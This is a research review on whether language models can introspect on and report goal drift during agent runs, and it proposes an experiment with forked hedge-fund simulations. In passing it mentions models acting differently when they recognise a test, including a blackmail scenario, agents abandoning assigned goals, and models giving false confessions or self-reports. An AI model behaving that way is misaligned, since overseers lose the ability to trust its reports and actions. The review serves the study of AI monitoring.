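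In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others, and attributes this to each model's access to its own learned abstractions, but doesn't think these results show that models are explicitly aware of how they process information.

Whether a model has privileged access to itself depends on the observer. A model's activations depend on its weights and the text in its context, unless someone alters the activations. An exact copy given the same text would therefore compute essentially the same activations and have access to the same information. The original could have an advantage over a person, a different model or a copy that lacks part of the text, but not over this exact copy.

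### Newer comparisons disagree

More recent studies have compared models' accounts of themselves with outsiders' accounts on a wider range of tasks. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to judge claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Each model learned to predict the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.

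*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that models' descriptions of themselves are mostly generic. A model's answers about itself fitted its own behaviour only slightly better than they fitted other models' behaviour (0.27 against 0.25). In another comparison, the average of other models' predictions about *themselves* matched a model's behaviour better than its own predictions did (0.35 against 0.24). A model asked whether it tends to drift might likewise describe language models in general.

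A model's general ability can matter more than whether it is explaining itself. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a stronger Qwen model sometimes explained Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although a different pair of models showed a self-advantage on one measure.

Other studies found a clearer advantage. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its other answers. Models' own explanations helped more than explanations from models in other families, even when those models were stronger. Reasoning models may have benefited from seeing their own chains of thought, but the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce them, also had an advantage. Because the study compared models only with those from other families, similarity could still account for some of the advantage.

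In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), a trained model explained its own current behaviour better than an external model that had learned to explain it. The researchers checked whether the trained model's behaviour had become easier to explain and found it had not.

Models can also learn to describe their own internal features from fewer examples than another model needs. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final performance, depending on the measure, after training on 0.8% of its features. Qwen3-8B, learning to explain Llama's features, reached 24% to 66% of its own final level. Singh and colleagues think Llama learns from fewer examples because it already works with activations in its own format, while Qwen first has to learn to translate them.

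It isn't clear why some of these tests find an advantage and others don't. Similarity can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen and Llama come from different families and neither had an advantage in *Would this change your answer?*

### Reporting preferences that came from training

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can report what drives their decisions. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was shopping for a flat. Each option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave every attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. A character chose the option with the higher total:

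score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here each w is a weight and each a is the option's normalised value on that attribute. A negative weight on ceiling height would make Macbeth prefer low ceilings.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 of these choices without stating the weights. They then estimated each model's weights from its new choices and asked it, in separate conversations, how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The weights were random, so the model couldn't guess them from common sense, and it couldn't see its earlier choices. The researchers then trained the models further on examples of accurate reports and tested them on characters whose weights had not appeared in those examples.

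| Correlation between reported weights and the weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After also training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one set of numbers that the other accounts for. GPT-4o's reports therefore accounted for about 29% of the variation in its weights before the second round of training and 55% after it. The training also improved reports about preferences the models already had, raising GPT-4o's correlation from 0.46 to 0.71, so the models had learned something general about describing their own choices.

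Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training a model to prefer low ceilings may also have taught it to say that it prefers them, much as a person might remember being a cautious driver without watching themselves while they drive. An outsider could also estimate the model's preference weights by observing enough of its choices, as the researchers did.

These preferences were lasting traits, whereas drift happens during a particular run. An agent with a stable liking for green companies might be able to report it from this kind of stored knowledge. But an agent that stops pursuing profit at step 14 because of a message at step 10 would need information about that run to report the change, which training can't have stored in advance.

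### Predicting labels taken from activations

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) studied a model's current activations more directly. The researchers borrowed neurofeedback, in which people see a live measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. They gave a model sentences describing moral or immoral acts, averaged its activations over each sentence, and measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction. They converted that measurement into a label of 0 or 1. After seeing many labeled sentences, the model had to predict the label of a new one.

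The models improved as they saw more examples. They did best on the activation direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and fairly well on some directions chosen only because the activations varied a lot along them. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity.

The labels came from the model's activations, but the model could predict them without monitoring those activations. If nearly every kind act has the label 1, a model can learn to give kind acts that label. Singh and colleagues tested this by shuffling the moral labels at random before choosing the direction. The new direction still gave each sentence a definite label based on the model's activations, but the label was no longer related to morality. The models' accuracy fell to near what they would have scored by always giving the more common label.

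For the directions chosen by variation, simple classifiers matched or beat the models' own predictions. These classifiers were trained on the numerical codes for the words in each sentence, before the network had processed them in context. An outsider with only the input could therefore do the task at least as well as the model.

They found the same problem in a 2026 experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicting beliefs. For example, a model might have learned that the capital of France is Paris but be given text that puts it in Rome. The model then had to predict which of three categories described the internal strength of each belief. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time about the original belief and 54% about the competing one. A classifier given only the codes for "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 55%.

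These controls show that the original successes didn't require privileged access, but models could still have it. A random direction in the activations may correspond to nothing the model uses, and people can't report the activity of an arbitrary group of neurons either. It is more natural for a model to track whether its current reasoning still helps answer the user's question.

Aoki and colleagues designed a stricter test of control, in which the text provided no clues. The model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and maximise a score, without knowing that the score came from its activations. For instance, the score might rise as the activations became more typical of a positive sentence. If the model could steer its activations, they should have become more positive when positivity raised the score and less positive when it lowered the score. In the main example, they became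 more positive in both cases, and even when the scores were random. Across four models and three sets of sentences, some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent. A model might be able to monitor a state that it can't control, so these results are weaker evidence about reporting drift than about deliberately correcting it.

### Representing a state or only varying with it

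Singh and colleagues don't count privileged access alone as introspection, because every computation in a language model uses its activations. A model that judges whether a film review is positive relies on internal states that an outsider can't see in the text, but nobody calls this introspection. Singh and colleagues therefore also require a second-order representation, which is a state that represents another of the model's states and doesn't merely vary with it.

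They compare this with a distinction in programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a "reflective" program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. They also give the example of the metal strip in an old thermostat, which bends as the room warms. The bend varies reliably with temperature, but that alone is no reason to say the strip represents the temperature. Something in the system would also have to treat the bend as information about the temperature.

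The untrained networks that Rubin and colleagues disturbed show variation, though they are unlikely to have any self-knowledge. Using activations from 256 tokens after a list of nine sentences, a classifier identified the disturbed sentence 21.5% of the time, even when the text never asked about a disturbance. The rate was about 11% when there was no disturbance.

Singh and colleagues don't offer a decisive test, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one thing represent another. They do suggest three kinds of evidence, which would apply to drift as follows:

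- The same internal signal should appear across different kinds of drift, such as a trading agent that starts favouring green companies and a medical answer that moves from whether a drug is safe to whether it works.
- The model should use the signal, for example to return to the question or to express doubt about its answer.
- The signal should follow drift itself and not a cue that often accompanies it. It should stay quiet when the user asks for a change of topic, and appear when the model answers a slightly different question on the same topic.

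A user might reasonably be satisfied with an alarm that works, whether or not it represents anything. But the third kind of evidence also has practical value, because an alarm that depends on a change of topic will miss drift that stays on topic.

### The dispute over what counts as introspection

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) propose a much less demanding "lightweight" definition. A report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. This definition resembles theories on which people understand themselves much as they understand others, by interpreting speech and behavior.

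Comșa and Shanahan apply this definition of introspection to two reports by Google's Gemini models. In the first, the model wrote a poem about elephants and then described its creative process, including that it had "read the poem aloud several times". It had not, and the account was probably an imitation of how human writers describe their work. In the second, the model judged whether its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, was high or low. The model can't read the setting directly, but it can look at how unpredictable its text is. They count a correct judgement as a minimal case of introspection because the setting affected the text and the text affected the report.

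Song and colleagues repeated the temperature test with four newer GPT and Gemini models. They asked for "factual" or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns and murlocs (video game creatures). The models nearly always called their temperature high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same text, and accuracy was no better than chance. A causal link between the real temperature and the reports existed in principle, but it was too weak to make the reports reliable.

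The first of Zakharova's three objections to the lightweight view, in *Missing the Subject*, is that introspection needs a lasting subject who has the thoughts and then examines them. A language model may handle successive steps of a conversation as separate events, possibly in different data centres. Its use of "I" doesn't prove that such a subject exists, any more than a fictional character's diary does. This objection may matter for whether a model has self-knowledge, but it makes little difference to a user who wants to know whether the work is still on task.

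The second ground is that people can't be wrong about whose mind they are introspecting. Someone who feels pain may misjudge its cause, but can't mistake another person's pain for their own. Models' reports rest on public text, which could just as easily support a judgement about another system. Experiments support this. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes accepted planted text as its own, and a model that takes over GPT-4o-mini's trades could write "I have drifted" about decisions it never made. Concept injection fits this argument less well, because models that detect it use information absent from the text. But internal information didn't stop Opus 4.1 from claiming a planted word as its own when an experimenter had altered its activations to match.

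Zakharova's third objection is that many systems monitor and regulate themselves without introspecting. For instance, a laptop that slows down when its processor overheats is responding to its own internal state. If that counts as introspection, the word no longer refers to anything special.

These views disagree about an agent that rereads its log and correctly reports that it has drifted.

| View | What introspection requires | Does the agent's report qualify? |
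|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | An accurate report that the internal state helped cause | Yes, if the state behind the drift led to the report through the text |
| Song, Lederman and colleagues | More reliability than an outsider could get for the same computation | No, if a second model would judge the log equally well |
| Singh and colleagues | Privileged access and a second-order representation | No, because the log alone is enough |
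| Zakharova | A lasting subject who can't mistake whose state it is | No |

Even on the lightweight view, an agent that says "I lost focus" after every run would not be introspecting, because it would say so whether or not it had drifted. Researchers can rule this out by checking that the agent doesn't report drift when its reasoning stays on task.

Comparing the agent with an outside reader is the most useful of these tests for someone supervising an agent, because it helps them decide whether to ask the agent or pay for a second reader. Using both can also help when they are equally accurate. If each missed 20% of drifted runs and their mistakes were independent, only 4% of drifted runs would be missed by both. In practice, two models reading the same log would probably rely on the same clues, as Napa and colleagues' models seemed to when they looked for edits, and so miss many of the same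 runs. An agent with privileged access would be more likely to catch drift that the second reader misses.

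## What can make a report of drift misleading?

The way researchers ask about drift can change how much drift occurs. It can also change how readily people or models admit to it, which psychologists call response bias. Both effects change the number of reports, so they are hard to tell apart. Psychologists have tested several causes of misleading reports in people, with partly conflicting results. Researchers have rarely asked a model about drift partway through a task, so the evidence for similar effects in models comes mostly from related experiments.

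### How often the question comes

In some experiments, people report less mind wandering when probes come more often. In *How few and far between?* (Seli, Carriere and colleagues, 2013), 101 people pressed a key in time with a metronome for about 13 minutes, interrupted by between 5 and 25 probes. People who had longer gaps between probes reported more mind wandering. The trend predicts that people would report it at 46% of probes spaced 30 seconds apart and at 79% of probes spaced three minutes apart. The second figure is uncertain because the average gap was only 51 seconds, and few people can have had gaps close to three minutes.

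People with longer gaps between questions reported more mind wandering, perhaps because their minds had more time to wander, or because people admit to wandering more readily when asked less often. Seli and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, response bias. People tap less regularly when their minds wander, yet those with longer gaps did not tap less regularly. But this check was weak, because irregular tapping and gap length each had a correlation of only 0.26 with reported wandering. If longer gaps affected tapping only by causing more wandering, the expected correlation between gaps and tapping would be about 0.26 × 0.26 = 0.07, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a study of 101 people.

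Later studies disagree about how much the frequency of probes matters. Schubert, Frischkorn and Rummel (*The validity of the online thought-probing procedure of mind wandering*, 2019) probed 177 students about every 30 seconds in one half of a task and every 60 seconds in the other. More frequent probes reduced reports of mind wandering by 10%. But Robison and colleagues found no difference between probing after 7% and 13% of trials, according to Kane, Smeekens and colleagues (*Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports*, 2021). Welhaf, Meier and colleagues (*A "Goldilocks zone" for mind-wandering reports?*, 2022) suggest that frequency may matter most when probes follow between 1% and 6% of trials. This would reconcile the findings, but nobody has tested the whole range in one experiment.

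Welhaf and colleagues reanalysed two large datasets and found that about eight probes per task are enough to measure how much one person's mind wanders compared with another's. Eight probes would be too few to find when a 200-step run drifted.

The main problem with probing a language model frequently is that every question and answer stays in its context. By the tenth probe, the context may contain nine earlier questions, each answered "no". Arike and colleagues' agents seemed to imitate their own past replies, so a model might answer "no" again because it gave that answer before. Researchers can avoid this with forked runs, in which they copy a run at a chosen step and question only the copy, so that no copy contains more than one probe. If they can't copy runs, they could randomly vary the number of earlier probes and check whether it affects the answers at the same step.

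### Wording and the answers on offer

Weinstein and colleagues (2018) counted at least 69 versions of the mind-wandering probe in 145 studies. To test whether the wording mattered, they had students read a lecture transcript for 20 minutes and interrupted them ten times, asking one group whether they were mind-wandering and the other whether they were on task. The first group reported mind-wandering at an average of 3.4 of the ten probes, and the second at 2.3. The groups did equally well on a test of the text, so the wording probably changed their answers rather than their attention.

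In both versions, "yes" was also the first option, so the students may have tended to agree with what the question suggested or to choose the first answer. Schubert and colleagues varied only the order of "on task" and "off task" and found no general effect on reports. Agreement is therefore the more likely explanation, although the students in Schubert's study were sorting words instead of reading.

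The number of answer options also affects how much drift people report. Kane and colleagues describe an experiment by Robison and colleagues in which people reported the most mind wandering when they could choose only between "on task" and "off task", less with three options, and the least with five. The longer lists gave people another option for thoughts such as worries about how well they were doing. Without that option, people seem to count such worries as on task.

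Kane and colleagues compared three kinds of probe in groups of more than 260 students. For the first, students reported what they had been thinking about. For the second, they reported whether any mind wandering had been intentional, and for the third, they rated how far off task they had been on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Question asked | Off-task reports, word task | Off-task reports, arrow task |
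|---|---|---|
| What were you thinking about? | 52% | 45% |
| Was the wandering intentional? | 49% | 34% |
| How far off task were you? | 48% | 31% |

The groups matched closely in the word task partly because the researchers counted a rating of 3 or more as off task, a cut-off they chose because it brought the third group closest to the other two. They used the same cut-off for the arrow task, where the groups differed, so the kind of question can evidently change the results. Students were also more confident about what they had been thinking than about whether they had intended it or how far they had drifted.

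A model that tends to agree might answer "yes" both to "Have you drifted?" and to "Are you still on task?" Researchers who asked only one of these questions would mistake that habit for evidence about drift. The answer format can also mislead. In one concept-injection prompt, Singh and colleagues told the model to start its answer with 1 if it believed there had been no injection and 2 if it believed there had been an injection. If the numbers always have the same meaning, a preference for one digit looks like a belief about the injection.

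The wording of a question and the order of its answers can affect how often a model reports drift. Researchers can account for this by using opposite wordings on separate copies of a run, swapping the order of the answers, and asking the same questions in runs that didn't drift. Suppose a model reports drift in 70% of drifted runs and 30% of undrifted ones when asked "Have you drifted?", but in 50% and 15% when asked "Are you still on task?" The second wording makes the model less likely to report drift whether or not it has drifted, but its answers separate drifted from undrifted runs about equally well.

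An agent that is fixing a broken tool is neither doing the assigned task nor abandoning it, but a yes-or-no question about drift forces it to pick one. It would help if researchers also let it answer that it is doing necessary side work, or that it can't tell.

### A question that brings the goal back

A probe could change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Wiemers and Redick (2018), in *The influence of thought probes on performance*, had 137 students do the digit task once with probes and once without. Their accuracy and reaction times were nearly identical in both. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured "no effect" by a factor of about 4.5 to 7, depending on the measure. This is fairly good evidence that probes don't disrupt a simple task, but it doesn't show that they leave mind wandering unchanged, because nobody can count how often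 it happened in the half without probes.

Probes also don't seem to affect how often people catch their own lapses. Kane and colleagues cite a study in which students reported their lapses during three lectures, only one of which included probes. The students caught themselves about equally often in all three.

Probes that people can see coming can affect both their reports and their performance. *The Effects of Anticipating Metacognitive Judgments about Mind-Wandering* (Safati and Smilek, 2026) describes two metronome experiments with 121 students each. In one condition, a progress bar moved across the screen towards red lines that marked when each probe would appear. Students who could see the lines reported less mind wandering, but they tapped less regularly in the last five beats before a probe. Their tapping was no different further from the probes. The researchers suggest that preparing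 to judge one's own attention uses some of the attention needed for the task. The effects were small but appeared in both experiments. They don't contradict Wiemers and Redick's result, because the students in that study couldn't tell when a probe was coming.

Answering probes may also affect what people say afterwards. *A Fresh Look at the Unconscious Thought Effect* describes an experiment in which people who had answered probes later recalled more off-task thoughts than people the researchers had only interrupted. The probes may have made the people who answered them notice lapses they would otherwise have missed or forgotten.

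The problem is probably worse for models, because a question about the goal puts the goal back into the most recent part of the context. *Drift No More?* (2025) reported that drift in long exchanges with language models levelled off by itself, and that reminding the models of their goal at the fourth and seventh turns reduced it. A probe such as "Are you still trying to maximise profit?" also reminds the model of its goal. This may be why GPT-4o began to correct its portfolio when Arike and colleagues asked about its goal.

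If researchers ask a model during a run whether its reasoning has drifted, a correct answer doesn't show that it had noticed the drift before they asked. The question may also change what the model does next, so its later behaviour is poor evidence of how the run would have continued. Researchers therefore need to continue a copy of the run without the question and study later behaviour there.

Researchers could also interrupt a copy of the run with an unrelated question, such as what time period the latest figures cover. If the model returns to its goal just as often after that question, the pause alone may be responsible. The drift question can also be worded so that it is less likely to remind the model of its goal. For example, "What is your current step meant to achieve?" doesn't name the goal, so the model has to supply it.

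The standing instruction behind self-caught reports is also a reminder, so researchers would have to compare how much models drift with and without it.

### Memory and inference in place of observation

People asked about their attention may not be observing it. In *How Do You Know If You Were Mind Wandering?*, Mathews, Bin Faiz and Brosowsky (2024) gave students three possible answers to each probe: on task, off task with a memory of their thoughts, or off task without one. Students remembered off-task thoughts at 24% to 40% of probes, depending on the task. At another 16% to 19%, they said they had been off task but couldn't remember their thoughts, which Mathews and colleagues call a feeling of inattention.

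Students who reported the feeling more often did worse in the digit task (a correlation of −0.35) and tapped less regularly in the metronome task (0.31). Remembered wandering had no significant correlation with performance in either task. Lapses that leave no memory may be more harmful, but students may also have noticed they were doing badly and concluded that their attention must have lapsed.

Schubert and colleagues found that students were more likely to say they had been off task just after pressing the key when they shouldn't have. A lapse in attention may have caused the mistake, or the students may have inferred a lapse from having made one. Inference can't explain all such reports, though. Kane and colleagues point to studies in which reported wandering also predicted errors that people hadn't noticed and poor comprehension of texts and lectures, where people get no obvious sign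 that they are doing badly.

On long tasks, the software around a model often shortens or summarises its context, which serves as its memory. If the summary leaves out the original instruction, the model has nothing to compare its work with. If the summary says that the fund "is moving towards sustainable holdings", the model may treat this as the assignment and honestly report that it is on task. If the summary mentions a departure from the goal, a model that reports drift would only be repeating the summary. Researchers should therefore save the exact context the model had when they asked it about drift, and score these cases separately.

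Models can also infer drift from results. GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim successful coding runs as its own than failed ones, and a model might similarly assume that a run drifted because it went badly. To test this, researchers need some drifted runs that turn out well and some undrifted runs that turn out badly. For instance, a trading agent that should maximise profit might switch to buying shares in green companies in a year when those shares happen to rise most. If the agent's reports of drift depend on its returns and not on the goal it pursued, it is judging by results.

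Asking about the content of the reasoning before asking about its causes also helps. Kane and colleagues draw on an argument by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson that people are often wrong about why they did something but know much better what they are currently attending to. Models have a similar weakness. Some, for example, invented reasons for leaving Einstein off a list. "What question is this paragraph answering?" is therefore a safer probe than "Why did you change direction?"

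### Saying what the experimenter seems to want

People asked about mind wandering might report more than they experience because they think the researcher expects it. The evidence that they do is weak. Kane and colleagues discuss an experiment by Vinski and Watter in which people who had first worked with words related to honesty reported less mind wandering than others. This could mean that people normally over-report it. But the original finding that such words make people more honest has failed to replicate, and Kane and colleagues are sceptical of Vinski and Watter's result.

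Other attempts to influence reports had no effect. Zedelius and colleagues' fake eye tracker didn't change how often people reported wandering when probed, and Robison and colleagues found no difference in reports whether mind wandering was described as good or bad. *Positively framing mind wandering does not increase mind wandering* examined whether older people report less wandering because they are reluctant to admit it. Describing mind wandering positively made no difference to how often younger or older adults reported it.

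Developers train models to give answers that people like, which may make the models easier to influence. When researchers warned models that someone might have planted text in their replies, the models flagged more of their own text as well. Concept-injection prompts state that half the trials contain an injection, which also suggests to the model how often it should say "yes".

Researchers could test whether expectations influence a model's reports by telling it in some runs that most agents stay on task, in others that most agents drift, and in the rest nothing about other agents. If the model reports drift more often when told that most agents drift than when told that most stay on task, whether or not it has drifted, its reports partly reflect what it was led to expect.

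### Recognising a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is in an experiment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved worse in the blackmail test after Anthropic suppressed signs that it saw the scenario as fake. A model that recognised a drift test might keep to its goal more carefully than it would in ordinary work. Mind-wandering research offers little guidance on this problem, because people in a laboratory always know they are being studied.

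If the model recognises early on that it is being tested, it may drift less, and the researchers will underestimate how common drift is. If it recognises the test only when it reads the probe, its drift up to that point is still genuine, but its report may not be. A question about "introspective access to your reasoning" is an obvious clue, whereas any user might ask, "Before you go on, is this still what I asked for?"

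Researchers could build their tests from real work and then ask a separate copy of the model whether each exchange looks like a test. They could compare drift reports from the runs flagged as likely tests with reports from the rest. This comparison would be limited because the flagged runs may differ in other ways and the model may detect a test without reporting it. Suppressing the activations linked to detecting a test would be a stronger check, but it requires access to the model's internals.

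### Trained habits of talking about inner states

Training also shapes how models talk about themselves, and it seems to have made Gemma reluctant to report injected thoughts. A model asked whether its mind has wandered might reply that it has no mind, without saying whether it is still doing the task. Training can also make models over-report problems. Some confess to misbehaviour that never happened, and reasoning models often write "wait" when nothing is wrong.

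Researchers can avoid some of this by asking about the model's work instead of its mind, for example "Does your last step serve the instruction?" They could also present the model's log as another agent's, to see whether the model recognises drift that it denies when the log is presented as its own.

The point in a task at which an agent is asked about drift may also affect its answer. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) describes tests in which agents reported their progress at set checkpoints. At some points where a report would have been wrong, the agents almost never gave one. The paper suggests that the structure of the exchange leads agents to withhold reports at those points. If so, the low false alarm rate is little evidence of how well they judged their progress. Drift researchers should therefore question agents at matching points in drifted and undrifted runs, for example always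 just after the agent has read a message.

The same researchers also repeated 11,520 checkpoint tests with the models' reasoning mode on and off, to see whether the setting affected their results. A drift study would need a similar comparison, because a model has a chance to reread its work only if it can reason before it answers.

### When the model and the scorer disagree about the goal

A report can look false because the model and the person scoring it have different ideas of the task. Mind-wandering research has this problem too. Kane and colleagues note that few studies describe how they defined mind wandering for participants, who may each have understood it differently.

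GPT-5-mini appeared to drift until Menon and colleagues explicitly told it to reinvest money it had already spent. Unclear instructions can't explain all the drift they saw, though. When they had models continue runs in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, a more explicit prompt helped some models resist the drift, but how much it helped varied between model families.

Drift is a matter of degree, so the scorer also has to choose a cutoff for counting it. In one experiment, Menon and colleagues counted a model as having switched its goal from profit to emissions if its average drift score over the last ten steps was above 0.8. That cutoff is reasonable for identifying a complete switch, but if researchers used it to score reports, they would count an admission of drift from an agent with a score of 0.75 as a false alarm.

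Before a run starts, researchers can ask a separate copy of the model what the instructions require in a few difficult cases, such as whether to sell old holdings. If its answers differ from the scorer's, the instructions need rewriting. Researchers can also score the reports at several cut-offs, or leave out borderline runs and say how many they left out.

### A scorer with the same blind spots

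When another language model decides which runs drifted, its mistakes distort the results. Suppose 20 of 100 runs really drifted, and the scorer labels 16 of them as drifted, along with 8 of the 80 that didn't drift. A model that reported exactly the 20 drifted runs would have a measured hit rate of only 67%, because its reports would include just 16 of the 24 runs the scorer labelled as drifted.

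Suppose the tested model makes exactly the same mistakes as the scorer. It would report the same 24 runs, so its measured hit rate would be 100% with no false alarms, even though it had missed a fifth of the drifted runs and wrongly reported a tenth of the others. It would score better than a model that reported drift more accurately. Real models won't share every mistake, but two models with similar training could share enough of them to make self-reports look more accurate than they are.

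Two scoring models can agree closely about drift and both be wrong. Researchers therefore need some runs in which they know about the drift without relying on the scorers, either because they caused it or because the agent's actions make it clear. People should also check a random sample of the runs, including ones on which the scorer and the tested model agree.

### Causes that the reasoning leaves out

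Scorers often rely on a model's chain of thought, which may not mention what drove its decision. An agent might buy green shares because of months of criticism but write only about expected growth. If it later says that it was pursuing profit throughout, its report will match its written reasoning, and a scorer who reads only the text may accept both. Their agreement isn't independent evidence that the report is accurate, because both could leave out the criticism.

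Researchers can test a suspected cause of drift by removing it. They could rerun the task several times from an earlier step, without the critical messages, and see whether the agent still buys green shares. If it usually doesn't, the messages probably influenced it, whatever explanation it gave. This tests the agent's explanation, but researchers can check whether it drifted at all by looking at its purchases.

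### Drift that the experimenter caused

When researchers cause drift by planting text or altering activations, models may detect signs of the intervention, such as an unfamiliar style or an abrupt change, rather than the drift itself.

A model may report drift in a passage inserted into its reasoning because another model wrote it, even if the passage stays on task. To test for this, researchers could have one outside model write two passages of equal length, one that continues to answer the user's question and one that answers a slightly different question. If the tested model flags both equally often, it is reacting to the change of author. Only the extra reports for the off-task passage are evidence that it noticed drift.

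A model that reports drift caused by researchers may not report drift that arises naturally. To check, researchers would have to collect runs that drifted without interference, however few, and see whether the same model reports drift in those. It would also help to cause drift in several ways, such as with distracting messages in some runs and planted text in others, because a model that reports drift under only one method is probably responding to that method.

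The table gives a warning sign and a control for each of these problems.

| Threat | Warning sign | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent probes | Answers depend on how many probes came before | Question each copy of a run only once |
| Wording and response options | Opposite questions get contradictory answers | Vary the wording and order; include undrifted runs |
| Reminder of the goal | The model returns to the task after the question | Keep one copy unquestioned; ask another something unrelated |
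| Missing or summarised context | The model takes its goal from a summary | Save the context and check that it includes the instruction |
| Inference from results | Reports follow success or failure | Include successful drifted runs and failed undrifted ones |
| Pleasing the experimenter | Reports follow the stated expectation | Vary what the model hears about how common drift is |
| Recognising a test | The model drifts less when the task looks artificial | Use realistic tasks and ordinary questions |
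| Trained habits | The model denies its own drift but sees it in the same log under another name | Ask about the work, not the mind |
| Ambiguous goal | The model defends what the scorer calls drift | Check the model's understanding before the run |
| Shared blind spots | The scorer and the model make the same mistakes | Use known cases of drift and human checks |
| Unwritten causes | Removing an unmentioned influence changes the behaviour | Rerun the task without the suspected cause |
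| Artificial drift | The model also flags planted text that is on task | Plant on-task text; test natural drift too |

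## How would a full experiment on a language model be run and scored?

A full experiment would collect a model's reports of drift from runs that drifted and from matched runs that didn't, then compare those reports with an outside reader's verdicts on the same text. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done all of this, so the design below is a proposal, though most of its parts come from published work. Napa and colleagues came closest, but they tested edited reasoning instead of drift and used no probes. The closest match by name, *Recognizing Mind Wandering* (2026), is a computer simulation of a person meditating, not a test of a language model.

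### Setting up the runs

The hedge-fund simulation would suit this experiment because a program can score the agent's holdings at every step. Suppose each run lasts 60 steps, and the system prompt tells the agent to maximise profit, including with money it has already invested. The experimenter would need four groups of runs:

- In pressured runs that drift, messages criticise the fund's emissions and the agent moves into green stocks.
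- In pressured runs that stay on task, the agent gets the same messages but keeps pursuing profit.
- In calm runs, the agent gets neutral messages of the same length and stays on task.
- In natural runs, nobody applies any pressure, but the agent drifts anyway.

The experiment needs to include pressured runs in which the agent stays on task. A model might report drift whenever its context is full of complaints about pollution. It would look accurate if the experimenter compared drifted runs only with runs without pressure, but it would wrongly report drift in pressured runs where the agent had stayed on task.

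Some models hardly drift under pressure. The experimenter could have such a model continue a run in which another model had drifted, as Menon and colleagues did, and ask about "the work so far" so that the model doesn't have to describe the other model's decisions as its own. Natural drift may be rarer still. If one ordinary run in 50 drifted, collecting 100 cases would take about 5,000 runs, so the experimenter might have to settle for a smaller set.

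A program would record the drift score at every step and mark the onset of drift, for instance as the first step at which the score passes 0.3 and stays above it for three rounds of trading. The marked onset will sometimes be late. In Menon and colleagues' simulation, the agent can't invest in some quarters, and the score carries over from the last quarter in which it could. If an agent changed its goal in its reasoning during such a quarter and said so, a crude scorer would count the correct report as a false alarm because it came before the marked onset. Someone should therefore read the reasoning just before each marked onset.

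The drift also has to be subtle enough that the model sometimes misses it. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could tell items they had generated from items they had been shown. All of the models recognised nearly all of their own items, so their scores differed only because of false alarms. A drift experiment that relied on sentences about rainforests could have the same problem, with models noticing nearly all of the drift. A small pilot would help the experimenter find drift that the model reports only some of the time.

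### Collecting the reports

To collect self-caught reports, the experimenter would add a standing instruction to the system prompt, such as "If your work stops serving the assignment, write DRIFT, say how, and continue." Some runs would leave it out, because the instruction may itself keep the agent on task. *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs* (2026) made a similar comparison by continuing saved agent runs with and without an added instruction to identify "the user's currently authorized goal" before acting. That instruction would be a poor choice here, since it makes the model restate its goal at every step.

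Reports are much easier to count if the model uses a fixed word. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) had to correct results from an automatic scorer that missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, often because the right answer was inside a longer sentence. After the correction, the model ranked first of four on the study's main measure fell to third. Someone still has to check what the model meant by the fixed word, since fund managers also use "style drift" for a change in what a fund buys. Similarly, the judge in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* could not count a model as thinking about a word just because the model mentioned it.

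To collect probe-caught reports, the experimenter would copy the run at a random step and ask the copy, "Does your current work serve the assignment?" The copy would also rate its confidence from 1 to 4. Another copy, made at the end of the run, would answer the retrospective question of whether the work had left the assignment at any point and, if so, when.

The outside reader would receive the instructions, messages, reasoning and trades up to the same step, and then answer the same question about "this agent". Using two readers would be worthwhile, one a different model and the other a fresh copy of the tested model that receives the log as a document. The experimenter would need to test a model whose full reasoning both readers can see.

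### What forked runs make possible

In a forked run, the experimenter copies the run partway through and asks the copy whether its reasoning has drifted, while the original continues undisturbed. This shows both what the model says when asked and whether it later flags the drift unprompted. This comparison isn't possible with people, because once someone has been asked whether their mind was wandering, nobody can find out what they would have done if they hadn't been asked.

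Forking also lets the experimenter give the same probe to, say, twenty copies made at the same step, to estimate the probability that the model says "drifted" there. By probing copies made at every step, the experimenter could find the first step at which the model reports drift when asked, and compare it with the step at which it reports drift without being asked.

A copy of an agent must restore its files, accounts and tools as well as its text. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) describes how to do this, though its purpose was to produce training data. At each fork, the software restored the same environment and reused the same task, history and visible tools. The model then tried three different next actions. After that action, each copy chose its most probable next token at every step, so later random choices could not explain why the copies ended differently. The same setting would help in a drift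 experiment, because the unquestioned copy should then continue much as the original would have.

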